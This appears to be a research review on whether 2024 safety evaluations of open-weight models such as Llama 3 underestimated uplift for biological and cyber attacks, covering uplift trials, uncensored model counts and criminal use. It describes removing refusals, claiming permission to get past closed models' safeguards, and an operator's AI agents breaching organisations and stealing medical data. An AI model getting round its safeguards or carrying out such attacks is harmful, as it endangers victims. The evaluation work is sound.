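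The two analyses measured different things. The risk score reflects what an attacker tried to do, how much the model contributed and how much harm could follow, but it does not predict whether an attack will work. Biasini judged the quality of what attackers built. A novice can ask for very dangerous help and still end up with a poor tool. Guru and colleagues found that the most dangerous attacker they had seen stood out mainly for its scaffold, which connected the model to hacking tools and let it carry out many stages of an attack by itself. The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many.

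### Hours, money and attempts

Meta's two-person teams planned for six hours, which adds up to 12 hours of work. One person working full-time for three months puts in about 500 hours, roughly 40 times as much. Meta's hacking volunteers had one hour with the model, and participants in the 2023 hackathon had one to three. Check Point Research reports that people on criminal forums estimate that a useful, unrestricted model on their own hardware takes $5,000 to $50,000 and 3 to 12 months of training. That is close to the hypothetical attacker's budget of $20,000 and three months.

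Longer studies would not necessarily have found more uplift, because people with only the internet would also achieve more in three months. A model might help a novice most on the first day, by explaining the basics, and then lose its advantage as the novice reads further. Or it might help most after several weeks, when an experiment has failed and no website explains why. A six-hour planning exercise can detect the first kind of help but not the second. The short studies therefore certainly underestimated what people could achieve with the model, but they may have overestimated or underestimated how much the model helped.

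Money was a smaller obstacle than time. Removing the refusals from Llama 2 70B cost about $200, and $36 of computing considerably improved a hacking agent. Many novices could afford this work but would not know how to do it.

The number of attempts separates tests from attacks most sharply. Suppose that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into any one organisation. An attacker who tries 300 similar organisations has a

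1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A tester who runs the same agent 43 times, the number of runs that Meta completed with Llama 3 in its ransomware test, has a 65 per cent chance of seeing no success at all. Llama 3's real chance may have been far lower, but a success rate too small for such a test to detect can still be enough for a criminal with many possible victims.

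### One skilled person can supply everyone else

The main reply to the defence is that attackers do not have to modify a model or build an agent themselves. Once somebody publishes one, it fits within every attacker's budget, and even the least skilled can start from the best version available. Testers therefore have to match the most successful of the people who publish, rather than the average attacker.

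A large number of amateurs can be hard to match. If 1,000 people modify models independently, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a particular improvement, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.993.

A company's red team may be far better than any one of these people and still miss something that one of them finds.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) counted the models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, from which someone had deliberately removed the refusals. At least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 of these uncensored models between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts made about half of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models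 persist elsewhere.

Producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025. An automated tool then reduced the work to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, says that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with weights edited to remove refusals in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. The increase came too late to affect the early tests, but when Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, a novice who wanted a model without refusals could already choose from hundreds.

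These counts are approximate because 10a Labs used a language model to classify the entries, did not check a sample by hand, and counted website entries, which can include the same model more than once. A larger count, in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), is even less reliable. It identified 11,598 uncensored models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, but included models that had never had refusal training. One of these, a plain pretrained model from Mistral with about 20 million downloads, accounts for about 11 per cent of all the downloads. Three-quarters of the 11,598 were compressed copies.

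Many of these models also refuse more often than a good helpful-only version would. In a sample tested by Lin and colleagues, uncensored models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 23 per cent for similar censored models. OpenAI's simulated attacker reduced refusals to nearly zero. A careful tester therefore gets fewer refusals than a novice who downloads the first uncensored model listed, though the novice can try another.

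People share scaffolds as well as weights. On GitHub, a website for sharing software, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 411 as openly malicious and 257 as cybersecurity tools. The applications averaged about seven "stars", or bookmarks from other users, so most probably had few users. Public frameworks for hacking agents may matter more. Anthropic says they give anyone who downloads them much of the scaffolding that a suspected state group used in 2025.

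The argument that attackers can use what others share is strong for refusals and scaffolds but weaker for dangerous skills. Hobbyists remove refusals mainly to write erotic fiction and chat without restrictions, and attackers benefit incidentally. Far fewer people have a reason to train a model on hacking and publish the result. Lin and colleagues found 413 models that their creators described as useful for offensive cybersecurity, less than 4 per cent of the total. Their classification of ten uses did not include biological or chemical weapons. Someone with the expertise to train a model for such weapons would also attract attention by publishing it.

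Testers in 2024 therefore needed to test models with their refusals removed and with the best public scaffold, because any attacker could download both. Whether they also needed to include expensive training in biology depended more on which attackers they had in mind. A tester concerned only with lone novices could reasonably have left it out, at the risk that a laboratory or company might later publish a model trained this way for legitimate use, which novices could then download.

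### What attackers did with open models

Most of the criminals security companies have observed using open-weight models made little effort. On forums Check Point Research monitored in early 2026, users with hacking backgrounds installed uncensored models and asked them for ransomware, phishing kits and other malware, much as they would use a search engine. The models Check Point names date from 2023. Advice on getting better results seldom went beyond writing prompts in English or using a less compressed copy of the model. People discussed fine-tuning but did not seem to do it. One seller of hacking tools concluded that running a model locally was "more of a burden than something productive".

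Tests of the models themselves suggest why. *Dark AI*, by the security company BI.ZONE, reports that none of the most popular uncensored models could produce a ready-to-use malicious tool. The best programs had a sound structure but broken parts, and the worst did not run. The models could speed up routine work for skilled attackers but could not make up for novices' lack of skill. A June 2026 Lawfare commentary similarly says that open-weight models could not carry out whole campaigns by themselves but were speeding up experts' work.

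Attackers can easily switch to an uncensored model, and they do when they need to. Biasini describes one who abandoned a model that refused a task and switched to an uncensored version, which did it. Most attackers in those logs did not need to switch, because telling a closed model that they had permission was usually enough.

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes the most detailed case involving uncensored open models. A lone operator in Taiwan built a system of 12 AI agents and attacked hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them, and Chinese open-weight models also refused. The operator then turned to uncensored models on local hardware, but these were less effective and made many mistakes. The operator had told the agents to work without asking questions, and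 they skipped a military base in Honduras because they judged it to be outside their task. Even so, the operator broke into universities and emergency services and stole medical data.

This operator combined a model without refusals and a scaffold with tools, two of the things critics say the early tests left out. The scaffold drew on public hacking platforms. Acronis mentions no custom training in its main findings. The case suggests that a realistic test of what a skilled individual could do would prioritize refusal removal and agents over fine-tuning.

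Reports disagree about how much criminals use custom-trained models. The threat-intelligence company Flashpoint wrote in mid-2026 that ready-made tools trained for cybercrime were widely available and could run on criminals' own machines. Check Point Research had found a few months earlier that fine-tuning was still an aspiration. Both could be right if a few people do the training and many download the result. But sellers also exaggerate, so an advertisement for a crime-trained model is weak evidence that one exists. Xanthorox, a criminal service, was advertised as a custom-built, self-hosted AI. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

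Almost all of this evidence concerns hacking and fraud. NPR reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research explosives, but that claim is hardly evidence of how hard they tried. Almost nothing is known about how hard people try to use open-weight models for biological or chemical attacks.

### Why private use is hard to see

An AI company can read the prompts customers send to its own service, but nobody collects prompts from people who run downloaded weights at home. The logs that Biasini studied came mostly from programs that connect to cloud models, and Anthropic's reports cover only Claude. A threat report that names an open-weight model doesn't necessarily show that the attacker downloaded it. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) mentions an earlier campaign in four countries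 that used Claude Code and DeepSeek, but attackers can use DeepSeek's models through DeepSeek's online service as well as by downloading them.

The attackers who are discovered are probably less careful than the rest. Analysts learned that AI had built VoidLink only because its developer left internal files exposed. Check Point Research warns that its evidence comes mainly from forums, where the most capable attackers leave few traces. Flashpoint adds that people who run their own models no longer need to ask for help or buy access on forums, so they become less visible as they get better at it. Avoiding surveillance is also a reason to choose open weights. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* predicts that the more capable ransomware groups will come to use self-hosted models by default.

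The lack of observed effort is therefore weak evidence that nobody is trying. It is stronger evidence about ordinary criminals, whose discussions researchers can read, than about skilled individuals or states.

Internet scans give a partial view of private use. SentinelLABS found that 48 per cent of the exposed servers offered models that could call outside tools, so many owners were running more than a plain chat model. At least 201 servers, or about 1 in 870, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore safety rules. This count is a minimum because the scan could not see most instructions, and properly secured servers never appear in such scans. The three most common model families on the exposed servers were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma 2.

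## Would fuller testing have changed the verdict?

Fuller testing would have raised the scores, but the early verdicts were wrong only if the models could have substantially helped people cause serious harm. None of the studies described so far repeats Meta's or Google's 2024 assessments with fuller elicitation and human participants, so most of the evidence comes from other models.

Defenders of the early verdicts can reason from stronger models to weaker ones:

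- Strong closed models from 2025, with fewer safeguards than the public versions, gave novices no measurable help with difficult laboratory work.
- Open-weight models from before 2025 were weaker, even after modification.
- A weaker model helps people no more than a stronger one.

If all of this is true, the older open-weight models probably gave novices no measurable help either, and fuller testing would have changed the scores but not the verdict. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with o3.

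The older models were clearly weaker in 2024, but people can keep retraining the weights, so the comparison may not hold for later versions. A weaker model can also help more than a stronger one when the stronger one refuses.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The main support for the argument is a randomised trial in the United States. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. From June to August 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without safety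 classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers.

The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

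| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks completed | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | – |

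Language models therefore made no significant difference to the main result, but several secondary results favour them. People with access to them completed the cell-culture task about six days earlier. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with language models completed 21 of them. A statistical model, which the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished, gives an 85.5 per cent probability that access to language models helps with a typical task.

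Twenty-five participants stopped early or missed too many sessions, 12 in the internet group and 13 in the other. The main analysis counted them as failures. Because the two groups lost almost the same number, dropout is unlikely to explain the null result. Dropout matters more for cell culture, where the difference is significant only among participants who attended regularly. Leaving people out after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, and the researchers compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

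The trial also had low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent with 80 per cent power would take about 250 people in each group, by a standard approximation. The main result therefore shows no measurable help from the models, but it doesn't rule out that they helped.

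The result is more informative about absolute risk. Four successes among 77 people give a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 13 per cent for the success rate of similar novices. So even with the best models of mid-2025, a large majority of such novices would probably fail to complete the central tasks in eight weeks. The participants also had some advantages over a lone attacker, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let them work on each task separately. But a determined attacker could continue for more than eight weeks.

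### Earlier trials with closed models

Two trials from early 2024, both of closed models, had already found no significant uplift. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) at the research organisation RAND asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks. Of the 12 teams in the main comparison, four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed models available in summer 2023.

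Specialists scored the plans on a nine-point scale. Teams with models averaged 3.30 and teams without them averaged 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). The published scores imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of having a model that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A large average gain is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible. No plan was good enough to count as "satisfactory".

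The critics' complaint about refusals applies to this study. One of the models refused many detailed questions, and the teams using it went back to ordinary searches. To see whether better prompting would help, Mouton and colleagues added a team experienced in jailbreaking. That team's plan scored highest, at 5.24, but judging by its chat logs, this seems to be mainly because the members read scientific papers carefully. Their plan also skipped the final round of discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

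OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse, while the students used the standard version, gpt-4-0613. Neither version had a browser or other tools. Participants had up to five hours to answer questions about five stages of creating a biological threat.

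GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. Groups of 25 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, by the formula used earlier for Meta's planning study.

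The biologists may have gained more than the students because they knew what to ask, or because their version rarely refused. The design cannot separate these explanations. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1 per cent of the biologists', and the students lost time trying to get around refusals.

The biologists' half of this trial gives some idea of what Meta might have found with a helpful-only Llama 3. In Meta's hacking and phishing tests, Llama 3 405B performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Nobody made the same comparison for help with biological weapons. If Llama 3 had helped experts about as much as GPT-4 did, a fuller test might have found a small gain that was hard to tell from chance. Meta would then have had to decide how large a gain was acceptable, a question OpenAI also left open.

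### Refusals, prompting and skill

Hong and colleagues disabled the classifiers but did not use helpful-only models, so any refusals that developers had trained into the weights remained. This probably mattered little, because the participants worked with harmless materials and could ask ordinary laboratory questions. Someone working with a dangerous pathogen might meet many more refusals and would gain more from an open-weight model without them, but a trial with harmless materials cannot measure that advantage.

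Poor prompting is a more serious limitation. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model find the problem. Some hardly used the models. Those who used them more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so more use alone might not have helped. The models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials for assembling DNA, and novices may not have recognised the mistakes. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

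Most lone novices would probably prompt badly too, so this part of the trial is realistic. But the trial does not cover a novice who downloads a purpose-built assistant made by someone more skilled. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, or for models with additional scaffolds and tools. The trial therefore cannot provide the upper bound that a complete test of released weights needs.

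The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect on cell culture, but nearly all their participants had very little experience, so they could not compare novices with trained biologists.

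A skilled person starts closer to success, so a small amount of help might be enough. But there are fewer skilled people, and some could succeed without a model. Applying the argument from stronger models to skilled people requires evidence about that group, which a null result for undergraduates does not provide.

### Planning and problem-solving at a computer

The laboratory trial is an imperfect comparison because Meta asked its participants to write a plan rather than grow cells. A study of computer-based work is closer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several mid-2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had taken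 four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three.

Ten of the study's participants did most of the written tasks, taking turns with and without models, and a few found some of the test questions online. But these weaknesses don't easily explain such a large effect, and most of the models were the same as in the laboratory trial. Strong models therefore did give novices measurable help with biology, including a lot of help with problems on a computer and an uncertain amount at the bench.

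The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Participants sometimes failed to get a model's best answer, or got it but did not accept it. A benchmark run without people can therefore overestimate what a novice would achieve, while a trial with untrained users can underestimate how much the model could help someone better at using it. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. If attackers could get past closed models' safeguards just as easily, removing an open-weight model's refusals would add less to marginal risk than its score without them suggests.

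In July 2026 researchers at Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights published a much larger study of planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 527 non-experts to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They tested one model, which they describe only as a pre-release frontier model. Some participants planned with the model from the start, some had only the internet, and others wrote a plan with the internet and then revised it with the model. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

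Gupta and colleagues set their threshold for material uplift before judging the results. At least one measure had to improve by a statistically significant amount and by at least 10 per cent of the scale, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed the least cause for concern, although specialists rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19 per cent of those they assessed.

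This supports the early verdicts on biology, with some reservations. Requiring an improvement in both new and revised plans makes it easy to miss help that appears in only one. Gupta and colleagues compared 49 biology plans written with the model from the start to 90 written without it. Groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about half a standard deviation or more, and correcting for multiple tests raises that threshold. The study also excluded people with substantial training, on the grounds that they can already plan such attacks and that safety policies concern newly capable people. That is reasonable for those policies, but it does not resolve the question about skilled users.

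A stronger model did help with radiological weapons, so the argument from stronger models doesn't settle whether older ones helped too. The company later changed its model and added filters, and Gupta and colleagues then found that the model no longer crossed the threshold. A publisher of open weights does not have this remedy.

Gupta and colleagues also list earlier trials by Anthropic. In a 2024 trial, 30 experts were given the ordinary Claude 3, a helpful-only version or neither, and there was no significant uplift. In a 2025 trial with only eight to ten people in each group, those planning with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Together with the GPT-4 trial, these results suggest that help with planning became much easier to detect between early 2024 and mid-2025. This supports the verdicts on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 at the time of release.

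This evidence is less reassuring about models that were retrained after release. Llama 3.3 70B gained about 15 points on PhD-level science questions when DeepSeek retrained it in January 2025. The retrained model might help novices with planning as little as Claude 3 did, or nearly as much as later models did. Benchmark scores cannot settle this, though a trial comparing the two versions could.

### An opposing view from RAND

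Two RAND researchers reached a much more worrying conclusion about models from 2024. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B in long conversations about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. They concluded that all three gave accurate guidance and could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon.

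Brent and McKelvey think standard assessments are mistaken about what such a user lacks. Many assume that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and cannot easily put into words. If that is true, a model that only produces text cannot supply the most important part. Brent and McKelvey reply that much of this knowledge can be broken down into smaller abilities, such as obtaining materials, choosing between methods and dealing with a failed step, and that a model can explain these once someone has described them in words.

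Their example is the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no formal scientific training but learned difficult chemistry from online sources and built a bomb in 2011. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their work, they consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses. They also object that common benchmarks test isolated facts and overlook the help a model could give people who already have some skill. They want tests of whether a model can guide someone through all the main parts of a technical project.

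This criticism differs from the complaint about weak elicitation, because Brent and McKelvey got their results by talking to the models, two of which were closed, without fine-tuning any of them. If they are right, Meta needed a different test, or a different view of what counts as dangerous help, more than it needed to modify Llama 3 further.

However, Breivik's example can also be used against the researchers' argument. He succeeded with the internet and no language model, which shows that a persistent person can learn difficult techniques alone, but not that a model would have helped. The researchers' conversations with the models also had no comparison group. The models could give correct guidance to researchers who knew what to look for, but a novice might not have asked the right questions, noticed errors or carried out the work.

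The laboratory trial gives each side some support. As Brent and McKelvey would expect, more than half of the participants with only the internet learned cell culture without a teacher, although many people had assumed that tacit knowledge would make this difficult. But very few participants completed all three central tasks, and access to much better models than Llama 3.1 did not noticeably raise that number. Good written guidance therefore does not reliably lead to success, at least for novices with eight weeks.

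Expert opinion has moved somewhat towards Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that current models can supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, and reports that some experts think models make weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. Neither statement quantifies the effect or is specific to open-weight models from 2024.

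### From a better plan to a greater risk

In December 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the studies then available and concluded that language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. Peppin, Reuel and their co-authors argued that researchers should study every stage of an attack, including access to materials, laboratory skills and release of the agent. They knew of no experiment linking better information to success at the later stages. They also noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had taken part in most of the trials, so the results were less independent than they looked.

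Their point about later stages lowers the absolute risk but not necessarily the proportional increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of making a workable plan, then a 6 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory, and then a 10 per cent chance of completing the remaining stages. The overall chance is

0.10 × 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.0006, or 0.06 per cent.

If a model raises the chance of a workable plan to 40 per cent and changes nothing else, the attack's overall chance of success becomes 0.24 per cent, which is still very low but four times what it was before. Whether that counts as "low risk" depends on how many people would try and how many could die, and an uplift trial measures neither.

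The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent. But a better plan could make the laboratory work easier, for example by avoiding a difficult step, or it could make no difference if the attacker would have failed in the laboratory anyway. Hong and colleagues' trial begins to fill the gap that *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* identified, but it covers only some of the laboratory work and starts with the materials already available.

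For biology, the evidence suggests that fuller testing would more likely have upheld the 2024 verdicts than reversed them. Helpful-only closed models of similar age produced small or undetectable gains, and most novices did not complete the central laboratory tasks even with much stronger models. The verdicts should still have been less confident, particularly about skilled users and about what people could later do with the weights. There is too little evidence to say that the verdicts on chemical weapons would also have held. Gupta and colleagues found no technical uplift, but the model did help people improve some practical aspects of existing plans.

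### Hacking needs a separate answer

Stronger models clearly help with hacking. By 2026, criminal and state groups were using AI agents in real attacks. The early verdicts on hacking therefore can't be defended by arguing that even stronger models give little help, so the case for them has to rest on tests of the older models themselves.

Tools and repeated attempts also matter more in hacking than in biology. An agent can try again within seconds, while a person in a laboratory may wait days to learn that an experiment has failed. In the earlier example, an attacker who made 300 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, was very likely to succeed at least once. With time for only four attempts, the chance would be about 4 per cent. Even noticing a success in the laboratory can require special equipment. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could send DNA samples for sequencing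 and get the result within a day, but attackers would have to arrange such checks themselves without drawing attention.

A low score from a single attempt is therefore less reassuring in hacking than in biology. Meta's tests left out much of what could have raised Llama 3's scores, and fuller testing would almost certainly have produced higher ones. But the models were still far from being able to attack well-defended systems alone. Llama 3.1 405B solved only three of the 40 professional-level Cybench tasks even when it had help with planning and memory, and Qwen2.5 32B solved only six even after later training in hacking.

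Meta's verdict on autonomous attacks was therefore probably right for difficult targets in 2024, although testing with a simple agent was not enough to establish this. The verdict is less certain for easy targets, because criminals can try many of them and Llama 3 might have got further with a better scaffold than it did in Meta's ransomware test.

The verdict on help for human hackers is less certain. A model can be useful without completing an attack, because a person can plan the work, give the model the difficult parts and correct its mistakes. A skilled user could divide a real task into steps, much as Cybench's guiding questions did for Llama 3.1 405B, though without the hints those questions contained.

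Meta's short hacking study was too small to rule out a large benefit for novices. A longer trial with an agent connected to the target could have found a substantial benefit, especially for experts. That result would have overturned the "low risk" verdict only if Meta had also decided how much faster or more successful the model could make attackers before it was too dangerous to release.
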